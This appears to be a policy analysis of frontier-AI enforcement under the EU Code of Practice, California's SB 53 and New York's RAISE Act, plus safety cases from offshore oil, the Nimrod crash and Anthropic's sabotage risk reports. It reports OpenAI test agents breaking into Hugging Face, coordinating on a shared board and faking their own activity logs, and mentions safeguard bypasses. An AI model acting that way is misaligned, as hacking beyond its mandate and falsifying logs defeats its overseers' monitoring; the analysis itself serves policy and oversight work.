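The maximum fine is 3 percent of a developer's annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million, and one with a turnover of €200 million up to €15 million, or 7.5 percent of its turnover. A large developer might risk a fine worth about 11 days of sales rather than delay its best model by two months, so the threat of losing access to the EU market is probably a stronger deterrent.

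A formal case could also benefit researchers by making public test results that would otherwise stay inside the AI Office. Documents from the proceedings are confidential by default, but the Commission can publish information that a company calls secret if it finds an overriding interest in disclosure. The company can object before publication.

### Whether there are enough people

The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff in July (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). The Code's Chairs had asked for 100 people in the AI safety unit. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, told Parliament that the unit had over 40 staff, out of more than 140 in the whole AI Office (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*). Most of the unit's staff have technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity.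 By comparison, the UK's AI Security Institute had more than 100 technical staff in 2025.

Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* reports that the safety unit and the unit for regulation and compliance have 71 people between them, and that the Commission expects to add about 40 posts in 2027. Even if all the new posts went to the safety unit, it would probably still have fewer than 100 people. The posts may also be hard to fill. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* described recruitment problems when the AI Office had about 125 staff, although the safety unit had attracted some top researchers.

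A rough calculation with invented workloads shows how much staffing matters. Suppose the AI Office supervises 30 models, each with one important test for each of the Code's four main risks, making 120 tests. If repeating a test takes five people 20 working days, repeating them all would take 12,000 person-days a year. A unit of 36 people working on nothing else has about 7,900 person-days a year, while a unit of 100 has 22,000.

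But the unit doesn't have to repeat every test. If it selected each test with a one-in-ten chance, the work would take about 1,200 person-days, or 15 percent of the smaller unit's time. For a company with three models and 12 tests, the chance of officials repeating at least one test would then be 72 percent, which seems enough to make most companies careful.

So 36 people could do a lot if they tested models regularly, and the contractors who are building tests for the Commission could take on some of the work. The law may be a bigger obstacle than staffing, because random checks do not clearly fit either of the two grounds for an evaluation. The AI Office could argue that a regular testing program investigates systemic risks, but a company might challenge this.

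### Experts, whistleblowers and customers

The AI Office has appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing and evaluation, according to Mätzler. It can also draw on the Scientific Panel, whose members the Commission appointed in June 2026 (European Commission, *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support*, 2026). Members serve for two years in a personal capacity, and most work in academia. Yoshua Bengio and Matthias Samwald, both members, helped lead the drafting of the Code's safety chapter.

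*The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (Future of Life Institute, 2026) describes the panel's strongest tool, its power to alert the AI Office to a systemic risk. An alert can give the AI Office grounds to evaluate a model even when the company's documents look complete. There is no public sign that the panel has issued one. According to the European Commission, the panel held a special meeting on 9 October about loss-of-control incidents, how well people can monitor models, and AI that improves itself.

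The experts warned that leading developers had inadequate security and safety practices and that many incidents might go unreported, according to Euronews, as summarized in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). If the experts are right about unreported incidents, officials need sources of information other than the companies' own reports.

The Commission can appoint panel members directly to evaluate a model, but it must consider whether they had contracts with any AI provider during at least the previous twelve months. The panel includes Marius Hobbhahn, a co-founder of Apollo Research, which tested GPT-6 Astra before its release. The rule doesn't automatically exclude people who had such contracts, so the Commission will sometimes have to choose between an evaluator with more experience and one with fewer ties to the industry.

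The AI Office also has three channels for people who know something that a company hasn't reported:

- A whistleblower tool lets people who work in the industry report illegal conduct confidentially, as McNeil (2026), in *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team*, describes.
- A complaint tool does the same for people who use AI products.
- A reporting channel serves downstream providers, the companies that build a general-purpose model into their own products.

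Employees and downstream providers could tell officials where to look. Suppose a company runs a sabotage test three times and includes only the best result in its Model Report. Officials reading the report would have no reason to ask about the other two runs, but an employee could tell them about those runs, and the AI Office could then demand the results. A downstream provider might notice that a model ignores limits which, according to the developer's documentation, it reliably obeys.

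The whistleblower tool meets at least part of the Chairs' request for a dedicated channel. It doesn't solve the problem Soder and Prović identified, because an engineer in San Francisco who sends a confidential report could still lose their job if the company works out who sent it.

### Enforcement so far

In an FAQ, the AI Office called "technical compliance dialogues" its preferred initial tool, according to WSGR Data Advisor (2026). It uses its formal powers when these talks don't resolve its concerns. The talks are quick, and companies may speak more openly in them. But they leave little public record, and the fines for misleading answers apply to formal requests, so a company probably wouldn't be fined for a vague reply in a meeting.

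The first formal requests went out on 24 August. They reached more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia, as reported by Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*. In an interview with Euractiv, Virkkunen described what the Commission wanted to know about safety:

- how companies prevent people, or an AI, from stealing a model
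- how much access they give outside evaluators, and what they do with safety recommendations from outside
- how they monitor the use of a model after release

The Commission also asked companies about copyright, including some that had not published a summary of their training data. The question about outside evaluators is useful because the answers could show whether companies are giving the access that the Code requires, though the public may never see them.

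In October, Euronews reported that the AI Office had sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about the summer's breaches. The companies had already voluntarily provided documents, which the AI Office judged insufficient.

Some details suggest that these letters were a second round, but this is not entirely clear. Constantin reports that Virkkunen named no companies in a speech on 14 October and listed almost the same topics as she had in August. Euronews might therefore have revealed only that OpenAI and Anthropic were among the August recipients.

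| | August requests | Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Recipients | More than 30 companies, mainly ones not already in informal talks with the AI Office | Two companies that were already in close contact with it |
| Questions | Security, outside evaluation, monitoring, copyright and training data | Details of the breaches, and whether they affected organizations based in the EU |
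| Reported reason | Start of enforcement, and gaps in what some companies had published | Voluntary documents were insufficient |
| Reported date | 24 August | October |

The October date and the questions about the breaches come from Stanciuc, who relays a Bloomberg report. Two rounds of letters therefore seem more likely, although the Commission doesn't appear to have published either.

There is no public sign that the AI Office has used its power to evaluate any model. In early December, a spokesperson told Bloomberg that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies from OpenAI and Anthropic. By September, ENISA was testing GPT-6 Astra as well as Claude Mythos 5, according to Cornelißen. Those tests may inform the AI Office, but they relied on negotiated access, and no one has reported that they were part of a formal evaluation under the Act.

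The Commission has not announced that any provider broke the rules either. Formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic could begin in December or January, according to Bloomberg's sources. They would probably start with the dispute over whether the Act covers internal testing. An unnamed Commission official told Euronews that the Commission won't enforce the rules during testing, but that the Act applies once a model escapes and affects the EU market. Some lawyers reject that reading. The AI Office could lose on this point without anyone examining whether the companies' tests were any good.

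This record gives the Code's defenders some support. The AI Office sent its first requests three weeks after gaining the power to do so, and it refused to accept what two leading developers chose to hand over. But so far it has only asked for documents. Until it tests a model itself, companies have little reason to fear that it will notice when a well-written report describes a bad experiment.

### Does a checklist make a duty checkable?

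Officials can also make checking easier by spelling out what a vague duty requires. The European Commission's October study of Commitment 8 is an example. It focuses on Measure 8.1, which requires a Signatory to allocate responsibility for systemic risk within the company. The study interprets the measure based on its wording, its purpose and related law, compares it with practice in other safety-critical industries, and ends with a detailed checklist.

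A checklist makes some failures easier to spot, because an official can go through a company's Framework, find the missing items and ask for an explanation. Without one, a company can claim that almost any division of responsibility is "appropriate". Small companies can also use the checklist to learn what the AI Office may expect of them.

How useful this is depends on what each item requires. Consider two items that an official might use:

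1. The company has appointed an executive to monitor systemic risk who has no responsibility for research or products.
2. Before each release in the past year, that executive saw the full evaluation results, and the company recorded any objections and what it did about them.

A company can meet the first requirement by giving its head of legal affairs another title. To meet the second, it needs dated records, which officials can compare with the release date and with staff interviews. The Commission can interview employees during an investigation, so it could also find out whether the executive ever objected to anything.

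The study's focus also limits its value to evaluation science. Measure 8.2, on resources, bears more directly on the quality of experiments because it covers staff, money, access to information and computing power. It would also be fairly easy to check. Suppose a team asks for 50,000 hours of processor time to test a model for sabotage and gets 5,000. An official could learn more about the likely quality of the test from that gap than from an organization chart. But the study covers this measure in less depth and offers implementation priorities rather than a checklist.

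The guidance therefore makes it easier to check whether a company has the right structure, but not whether the structure improves its decisions. The study offers a way to check the second, because it takes account of *effet utile*, the principle that courts should read EU law so that it has a practical effect. On that reading, a committee that never sees a test result would not satisfy the duty, even if it met every formal requirement. The AI Office could apply this by asking each Signatory for one decision in the past year that its risk officers had changed, with records to prove it.

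## Frontier AI laws outside the EU

The AI Office can demand almost any document about a model, but the public has to trust the office to notice a weak test. California and New York rely more on publication. Their laws make the largest developers publish a Framework, and the state can sue a developer that breaks its published promises.

### Who has to comply

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) took effect on 1 January 2026 and applies to companies that have trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations. This threshold is ten times the EU's, and the count includes later fine-tuning as well as the original training run. Most of the duties apply only to "large" developers, those with revenues above $500 million in the previous year. A startup with revenues of $300 million could therefore release the world's most capable model without publishing any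 test results.

The law covers catastrophic risk, meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight; or evading the control of its developer or user. Harmful manipulation is not on the list. A cyberattack in which a criminal directs the model step by step might also fall outside the definition, although the Code's risk of cyber offence would cover it.

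New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act uses the same definitions. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

### What developers must publish

Under SB 53, a large developer must publish its Framework and comply with it. The Framework must cover ten subjects, including how the developer sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities and how it manages risks from models it uses internally. If the developer materially changes its Framework, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

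With each new model, the developer must also publish summaries of its risk assessments and their results, and disclose to what extent outside evaluators were involved. It can do this in a system card. The developer can remove trade secrets and security-sensitive details, but it must describe what kind of information it removed and why.

SB 53 can expose a poor evaluation, but it sets no standard for the tests themselves and so can't require a better one. Staff of a California Assembly committee wrote that the law "simply requires developers to explain whether and how they assess" catastrophic risks. A developer whose Framework relies on one old benchmark could probably comply by running that benchmark.

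California's law doesn't require outside testing either. An earlier draft required annual third-party audits from 2030, according to another California Assembly analysis, but the final law left them out. New York doesn't require audits. Illinois, the third state to pass a law of this kind, will require independent audits from January 2028, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026).

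### What developers must tell the state

California's Office of Emergency Services receives two kinds of confidential report, one of which covers "critical safety incidents". A developer must report these incidents within 15 days of discovering them. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

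The other is a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from the developer's internal use of its models, normally due every three months. This covers models the company never releases, to which the EU's duty to report incidents may not apply. But the law doesn't specify how thorough the assessment must be. Arnold and Llerena warn that a company has a reason to skip risk assessments, or do them badly, if doing them well only gives it more to report.

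SB 53 also protects some whistleblowers. A developer can't punish employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents for reporting a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. SB 53 doesn't cover reports to the EU's AI Office, so an employee who made one would need protection from another source.

New York's version, set out in the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, differs in a few ways:

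- The Framework must describe the developer's practices "in detail".
- The deadline for reporting an incident is 72 hours after the developer has reason to believe that it happened.
- A new office in the Department of Financial Services administers the law and can make rules. Large developers pay its costs.
- Large developers must file a statement of their owners and contacts every two years. The office will publish a list of those that have filed, according to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428*.

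The list sounds bureaucratic, but it would tell researchers which companies accept that the law covers them.

California's maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. New York's is the same for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The original New York bill allowed $10 million and $30 million, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. For a developer with annual sales of $20 billion, $1 million is about 26 minutes of sales, while the EU's maximum fine is about 11 days of sales. Bad publicity is probably a greater deterrent than the fines in both states.

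### South Korea

South Korea's AI Basic Act has applied since 22 January 2026. It places safety duties on operators of AI systems trained with at least 10^26 operations. According to the law firm Cooley (2026), these operators may have to carry out a risk management plan and protect users throughout the system's life.

Jie (2026) reported in *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* that South Korean officials called these duties a world first. This is true only among countries, since the EU's duties had already applied for five months and California's for three weeks. Yoo (2025) reported in *South Korea sticks with draft AI-law decree, pledges flexible management* that the government also promised to enforce the law flexibly and suspend fines temporarily.

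### How the American laws compare with the Code

| | EU Code | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation standard | At least state of the art | None; the developer describes its own approach | None; the developer describes its own approach in detail |
| Public documents | Summaries of the Framework and Model Reports, where necessary | The Framework, with explained redactions; summaries of risk assessments at each release | Same as California |
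| Regulator's documents | Full Framework and Model Reports | Summaries of risk assessments for internal use | Same as California, plus the statement of owners and contacts |
| External testing | Required before release, with two exceptions | Not required, but the developer must disclose how far it used outside evaluators | Same as California |
| Incident deadlines | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 15 days, or 24 hours for imminent danger to people | 72 hours, or 24 hours for imminent danger to people |
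| Power to test a model | Yes, under the AI Act | None specified | None specified |

The Code asks much more of the tests and gives the regulator much more to read. The American laws give the public more.

### Why the Hugging Face breach didn't count

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi et al., 2026) describes SB 53 as a way to generate evidence about AI risks for future policy. The law's first big chance to produce such evidence came when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. At a hearing on 10 August, an official from the Office of Emergency Services said that the breach "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site.

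The definition of a critical safety incident explains why. It covers only four situations:

1. Somebody gains access to a model's parameters, or steals or changes them, and this leads to death or injury.
2. A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm.
3. A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
4. A model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside a test designed to elicit such behavior, and in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

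Nobody was hurt at Hugging Face and the damage was far below $1 billion, so only the fourth could apply. In July, Arnold and Llerena thought it was unclear whether the agents had deceived OpenAI, because the public didn't know whether the agents had tried to hide their actions. They thought the second condition was arguably met, since OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking skills and hadn't planned an attack on a real company. The last condition seemed the hardest to meet.

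The evidence of deception became stronger after the hearing. In late August, METR and Redwood Research published an investigation that found the agents had faked parts of their own activity logs. About 1,200 agents had found a shared message board, and 700 had joined the attack. Faking logs looks a lot like deceiving a developer to get around its monitoring. Whether the agents' behavior also shows a materially increased risk of catastrophe is a matter of judgment, and the state has not publicly changed its view.

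The definition is poorly suited to research because a developer has to report an incident only if it already knows that the incident shows increased catastrophic risk, and officials would need the report to judge that risk. The Code's category of serious cybersecurity breaches is much simpler to apply, despite the dispute over whether it covers internal testing.

The investigation also shows that a company can restrict what outside researchers examine when access is voluntary. Mission Local reports that OpenAI limited the investigators to the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although it had noticed irregular activity in May. The investigators also agreed not to examine how well the company's safeguards and response had worked.

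### Alleged breaches and missing numbers

Most of the public record of compliance comes from watchdog groups. In February 2026, one group claimed that OpenAI had broken SB 53 when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model. Nolan (2026) reports in Fortune that OpenAI disputed this, saying that the wording of its Preparedness Framework was ambiguous and that the model's safety report was meant to clarify it.

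*OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports a simpler allegation, made in September by the Midas Project, which monitors AI companies. OpenAI had committed to publishing risk assessments, including for loss of control, but the group said the company had not done so for its Astra models. If the group is right, this could be a breach even if OpenAI's private assessments were excellent.

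There is no public sign that a court has found a violation of SB 53 or that California has collected a penalty. Attorney General Rob Bonta is investigating the Hugging Face breach. Even if OpenAI didn't have to report the incident, he could ask whether the company followed its published Framework. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying".

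The number of incident reports is also unknown. The reports are exempt from public records requests, and Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, the state's page for submitting them, gives no count. From 2027, Cal OES must send the governor and the Legislature a yearly report with anonymized, combined information about incidents. The first report may contain very little if even the Hugging Face breach didn't qualify. New York's yearly reports begin in 2028.

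### Attempts to weaken and strengthen the state laws

The White House has tried to limit state AI laws through an executive order. According to IAPP, the order relies on Justice Department lawsuits and cuts to federal broadband funding. An executive order can't repeal a state law, and New York enacted the RAISE Act soon after the order. But SB 53 doesn't apply where federal law overrides it, so Congress could still replace it. Federal rules are still only proposals. One is the Great American AI Act, a bipartisan discussion draft that, according to DLA Piper (2026), would require large developers to hire federally licensed auditors.

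The summer's breaches increased the pressure for stricter rules. OpenAI's leaders had opposed SB 1047, a tougher California bill that would have required annual audits. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. OpenAI has now asked the state to strengthen SB 53, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

In November, California published recommendations that would bring its rules closer to the EU's and in places go further. The state would set baseline standards itself, require independent testing throughout a model's development, and be able to order an emergency shutdown (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). The recommendations are not yet law. California recently passed two laws on AI auditors, but neither requires a developer to hire one (Moses, *California State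 Politics AI Safety Overview*, 2026).

### One document for two regimes

Some developers write one document for both the EU Code and California's SB 53, which makes it hard to attribute the document to either one. OpenAI does this, and Anthropic seems to as well. California doesn't seem to publish a list of Frameworks, so nobody can easily count how many exist because of SB 53.

Comparing what California's SB 53 and the Code require helps divide some of the credit between them. SB 53 probably deserves more credit for making the documents public, because the Code requires companies to publish only summaries, and only where necessary. Anthropic published its compliance document in December 2025, just before SB 53 took effect and eight months before the EU could impose fines. Mistral AI signed the Code but hadn't published a Framework by June 2026, and it may be too small for SB 53 to require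 one. The Code deserves more credit for the sections on harmful manipulation, which SB 53 doesn't require.

### Do researchers gain more from public or confidential documents?

The best argument for publishing a Framework is that anybody can check it. The Midas Project noticed that something seemed to be missing using only OpenAI's public commitments and website. It couldn't have done this with a Framework that only the AI Office can read. Outsiders may also ask better questions than officials. Arnold and Llerena point out that many of the most useful questions about the Hugging Face breach came from academics, online skeptics and employees of AI companies, including OpenAI's competitors.

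The best argument for confidentiality is that it lets companies disclose more. A Model Report should contain tasks and transcripts that a public summary would leave out. If the AI Office uses them to get better tests from other companies, researchers might eventually benefit without reading the report.

California's approach can also discourage clear promises. A company that commits to delaying any model with a sabotage rate above 1 percent risks a penalty if it releases one at 1.2 percent, while a company that promises "appropriate" action above an unspecified level risks much less. The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex was about ambiguous wording of this kind. New York's requirement for detail and the Code's list of what a Framework must contain may help.

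California's law currently serves outside researchers better because they can read the documents it requires. But those documents are more useful for checking whether companies keep their promises than for learning how models behave. The EU's Model Reports would be more useful to an alignment researcher studying model behavior. The EU could offer outside researchers more if the AI Office published anonymized findings or let vetted researchers read parts of the reports.

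Regulators could also check what a company says under one regime against what it says under the other. If a company publicly states in California that a risk is low but gives the AI Office worrying results, it may have broken SB 53's ban on misleading statements. California's attorney general would need to see those results to prove it. Arnold and Llerena note that Article 78(5) of the AI Act allows the EU to share confidential information with non-EU countries that have signed a confidentiality agreement. It is unclear whether a single American state could sign one.

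## Safety cases in hazardous industries and in AI

California and New York require developers to describe how they assess risks, but not to argue that a model is safe. In Britain, operators of many dangerous installations must write a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The practice began in Britain's nuclear industry in 1965 and later spread to fields such as healthcare and self-driving cars, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a paper on safety cases for AI.

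The Code calls for something similar to a safety case in its Model Reports. Other industries have used safety cases for decades, and at least one of those cases was almost worthless.

### How a safety case works

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) divides a safety case into an objective, an argument, evidence and a scope. The objective must be an outcome, such as "the system is safe enough". "We used state-of-the-art tests" doesn't qualify, because a company can run excellent tests and get alarming results. The scope states the conditions under which the argument holds.

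The writer breaks the top claim into smaller claims until each is specific enough to support with evidence. A good safety case also lists its defeaters, which are reasons to doubt part of the argument. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) distinguishes three kinds:

- A rebutting defeater is evidence that a claim is false.
- An undermining defeater is a reason to distrust the evidence.
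- An undercutting defeater is a reason why the claim doesn't follow, even if the evidence is sound.

Suppose a company wants to show that its chatbot gives novices no meaningful help towards a biological weapon. It tests people on harmless laboratory tasks that stand in for the dangerous ones, and counts help as meaningful if it raises their success rate by more than 5 percentage points. The claim covers the public version of the model, with its current safeguards, for six months.

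| Sub-claim | Evidence | Where it could break |
|---|---|---|
| The company knows where novices would need help | Interviews with outside biosecurity experts | Rebutting: another expert identifies a step they missed |
| The public version barely helps novices with the stand-in tasks | A trial with 100 novices who use the model and the internet, and 100 who use only the internet | Undermining: the trial is too small, or the participants don't try hard |
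| Novices can't get around the safeguards | Professional testers fail to do so in 20 hours | Rebutting: somebody posts a working method online |
| Results on the stand-in tasks carry over to weapons | Experts compare the skills involved | Undercutting: participants had a week, but an attacker could take a year |

In the trial, 8 of the 100 people with the model succeed, compared with 6 of the 100 without it. This 2-point difference is below the company's limit, but the margin of error is about 7 points, so the model could be adding as much as 9 points. With about 560 people in each group, the margin would shrink to about 3 points, and the same difference would barely support the claim.

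The safeguards are probably the weakest part. According to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, every system the institute tested was vulnerable to some form of bypass. The time its experts needed to find a general bypass rose from minutes to several hours between model generations. That is progress, but a novice can copy an expert's method without any skill.

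A company could avoid relying on safeguards by arguing that its model lacks the relevant abilities. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024) shows how to make this "inability" argument about cyberattacks. The argument has probably become hard to make about biology for the best models. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares models with PhD-level experts, rather than novices, at writing laboratory protocols.

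The table also shows the company what to watch for after release. If a working bypass appears online, the third sub-claim fails, and the company has to fix the safeguard or find another reason to think the model is safe.

### Offshore oil after Piper Alpha

On 6 July 1988, a leak caused explosions that killed 167 of the 229 people on Piper Alpha, an oil platform in the North Sea. Until then, British offshore operators had followed detailed safety rules. According to *What Difference has the Cullen Report made*, by Acheampong, Phimister and Kemp, these rules encouraged a compliance mentality and gave companies little reason to study the particular risks of their own platforms.

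A public inquiry under Lord Cullen recommended safety cases instead, and regulations followed in 1992. Each operator had to show that it had reduced, or would reduce, the risk from major accidents to the lowest level reasonably practicable. After November 1995, nobody could legally run an installation unless the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the regulator, had accepted its safety case.

HSE's *An interim evaluation of the Offshore Installation (Safety Case) Regulations 1992* (1995) reports that by March 1995 officials had raised 13 problems that operators had to solve before HSE would accept a safety case, and 575 that might prevent acceptance. As a result, one operator replaced six mooring lines on a floating platform, and another agreed to protect the routes to its lifeboats from heat. The owner of one drilling rig failed to show that its risks were tolerable, withdrew the safety case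 and stopped marketing the rig in the UK.

The effect on accidents is less certain. HSE looked at 13 safety cases with enough data to compare risks before and after planned improvements. Predicted deaths fell from 4 a year to about 1.2. But the operators calculated these figures themselves, and three old platforms accounted for 82 percent of the reduction. HSE, which was evaluating its own regime, accepted that the regulations were unlikely to be the only cause. In a survey by outside researchers, 9 of 21 companies said the regulations had directly influenced how they managed safety. Most of the others gave more credit to Cullen's report.

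Acheampong and colleagues counted actual leaks of oil and gas, the kind of event that can lead to another Piper Alpha. After they accounted for factors such as a platform's age and location, leaks fell by about 3.2 percent a year from 1995 to 2011, which adds up to roughly 40 percent. There are three reasons for caution:

- The data they analyzed begin after the regulations took effect, so they can't show what happened before.
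- The downward trend was no longer statistically significant once they included the price of oil.
- In their year-by-year estimates, leaks stayed close to the 1995 level until 2004 and fell mainly after that. The delay might reflect slow learning, an amendment to the regulations in 2005, or something unrelated.

The regime clearly changed equipment and decisions and probably made platforms safer, but nobody has shown by how much. Companies had spent an estimated £1.2 billion to £1.4 billion on it by the end of 1995, and many managers found the process too bureaucratic.

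HSE thought the indirect effect of its scrutiny might be as large as the direct one, because companies assess risks more thoroughly when they expect officials to probe their work. The AI Office could have the same effect, but only if companies believe it can recognize a bad argument.

### The Nimrod Review

On 2 September 2006, a British military aircraft, Nimrod XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refueling in the air. All 14 people on board died. The fire most likely started when fuel overflowed and touched a hot duct.

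The aircraft's safety case should have identified this danger. It had taken nearly four years to write and cost more than £400,000, according to the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of deviance*.

The lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave investigated, and the UK government published his findings as *The Nimrod Review* (2009). In the executive summary, which a training company reposted as *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, he called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish". He blamed three organizations:

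- BAE Systems, which drafted most of it, left 40 percent of the hazards "Open" and 30 percent "Unclassified", and deliberately didn't tell its customer the extent of this. The fire hazard was among them.
- The Ministry of Defence's Nimrod team didn't read BAE's reports carefully. It later rated the fire hazard "Tolerable".
- QinetiQ, the independent adviser, signed off on the work without reading any of BAE's reports.

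Many of those involved assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown for 30 years, so they treated the safety case as paperwork. The Code's exemption for "similarly safe or safer" models could encourage the same habit, since a company may compare its new model with an older one that has caused no known disaster.

Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases and believed that a competent one would have revealed the fire risk and saved the aircraft. In a speech to the oil industry, *Leadership & Culture, Principles & Professionalism, Simplicity & Safety* (Haddon-Cave, 2013), he criticized "paper safety" and repeated Lord Cullen's view that a safety case should be an aid to thinking. He had recommended that the military rename safety cases "Risk Cases", write them in-house, and keep them short and easy to understand.

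Calling the document a "Risk Case" instead of a safety case is useful because it may prompt an engineer assessing an old aircraft to look first for hazards, such as fuel near hot pipes, rather than for reasons why the aircraft is safe.

### Does arguing for safety blind people to danger?

Nancy Leveson, an MIT engineer who studies accidents, objects to the method itself because it encourages confirmation bias. People who have to argue that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is, and to overlook or explain away evidence that it isn't. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) notes that the problems Leveson identifies resemble those Haddon-Cave found.

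Suppose the company in the biology example runs its trial twice, and the model adds 2 points the first time and 7 the second. The safety team studies the second trial closely, finds that some participants shared notes, and excludes that trial. Participants may have shared notes in the first trial too, but nobody checks because the result was welcome, so the team can reach the wrong conclusion without anybody lying.

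Leveson would rather have companies follow a required process. In a mailing-list post titled *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits*, Leveson (2014) argued that a company following such a process doesn't select what to tell the regulator or ignore negative evidence. The process would require the company to report both trials.

Safety case researchers Habli, Alexander and Hawkins call the risk of confirmation bias a credible criticism of the method, although they reject some of the other objections. Hobbs (2015), in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, goes further and writes that avoiding the bias is "extremely difficult, or even impossible".

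One response is to have someone with no stake in the result try to break the argument. A summary of the mailing-list debate, *Fwd: NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits*, includes the point that safety cases increase the need for strong adversarial review. The Nimrod safety case had an independent adviser, so appointing one is not enough. The reviewer must also read the evidence, have time to question it, and be able to report disagreement to someone who can act on it.

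Another reply is to make the company search for evidence against its own claims. It would have to list the possible defeaters, explain how it looked for each one, and report what it found. This would help with the discarded trial, but the company could still leave out the defeater that worries it most. Combining the two replies makes sense. For example, a company could pay a second team to argue that the model is unsafe, and give the regulator both arguments.

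Leveson's alternative also has a drawback. Piper Alpha exploded under a regime of detailed rules. In AI, test methods change so quickly that a fixed procedure might be outdated within months, and a company could follow it while missing a new danger. The best compromise may be to fix the rules on honesty, such as a requirement to report every trial, and leave the choice of tests open.

### Measure 7.2 as a safety case

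Measure 7.2 of the Code's safety chapter requires much of what a safety case contains, though it does not use the term. In the text reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, the Model Report must justify accepting the risks, which supplies the objective and the argument. It must also give the conditions under which that justification would fail, which are close to a list of defeaters. The evidence is elsewhere in the Model Report, and the duty to update the report should keep the argument current while the model is on the market.

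| | UK offshore regime of 1992 | The Code |
|---|---|---|
| What the company must show | Risks from major accidents are as low as reasonably practicable | Systemic risks are acceptable under the company's own criteria |
| Regulator's approval | Required to operate | Not required before release |
| Regular updates | Originally every three years | Every six months for a company's most capable models, with exceptions |

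Offshore operators had to make a platform safer if they could do so cheaply, even when its risk was already tolerable. Under the Code, a company whose model stays within the limits the company has set doesn't have to reduce the risk further, even if a simple safeguard would halve what remains.

Measure 7.2 also leaves out several things that make a safety case easier to check. The company doesn't have to link each claim to its evidence, so an official may read a justification and 200 pages of results without knowing which result supports which claim. The company must foresee what could undermine its argument later, but it doesn't have to search for reasons the argument might already be wrong. Outside evaluators test the model, but nobody outside the company has to review the justification before it reaches the AI Office.

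The AI Office may also receive a Signatory's conclusion before most of the evidence. A Signatory that uses the Code's 15-day extension must still send its justification without delay in an interim report, but the detailed test results can arrive up to three weeks later.

The AI Office could fix much of this through guidance. It could ask each Signatory for a table like the one in the biology example, listing every claim, the evidence for it and the strongest known objection. A company that has done the work could probably fill it in within a few days. Inability to complete the table would indicate gaps in the safety work itself.

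### Safety cases for AI in practice

The AI Security Institute (AISI) has done some of the early work on safety cases for AI. Its researchers helped write the safety case template for cyberattack risks. In 2025 they also worked on outlines of safety cases for monitoring an AI agent that might leak data and for training models through debate. These outlines show what evidence a developer would need, but they don't establish that any particular model is safe. AISI's *Our Research Agenda* describes a broader program of studying AI risks and testing ways to reduce them.

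The clearest examples for real models come from Anthropic. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, October 2025) assessed whether Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 might act on goals of their own in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe, and concluded that the risk was very low but not fully negligible. A LessWrong post, *Summary and comments on Anthropic's pilot sabotage risk*, said this was the first time a developer had made "something like a safety case for a model".

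Anthropic published the report with two reviews, one by its own staff and one by METR. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) drew on the redacted and unredacted drafts, so METR could see what the public version left out. METR agreed with the overall assessment. METR's review was much closer to real scrutiny than anything the Nimrod safety case received, though METR still relied on Anthropic for most of the evidence.

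Anthropic wrote another sabotage report for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, and METR reviewed two versions of it. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) covers the text of 11 February, and its second review covers a revised text of 3 March. There, METR found the evidence generally clear but thought more analysis would improve the report in places. METR (2026) expected Anthropic to revise the public version along the lines of the March text. It also listed the differences between its two reviews in an appendix, so outsiders can see how its opinion changed between drafts, which is rare for a company's safety documents.

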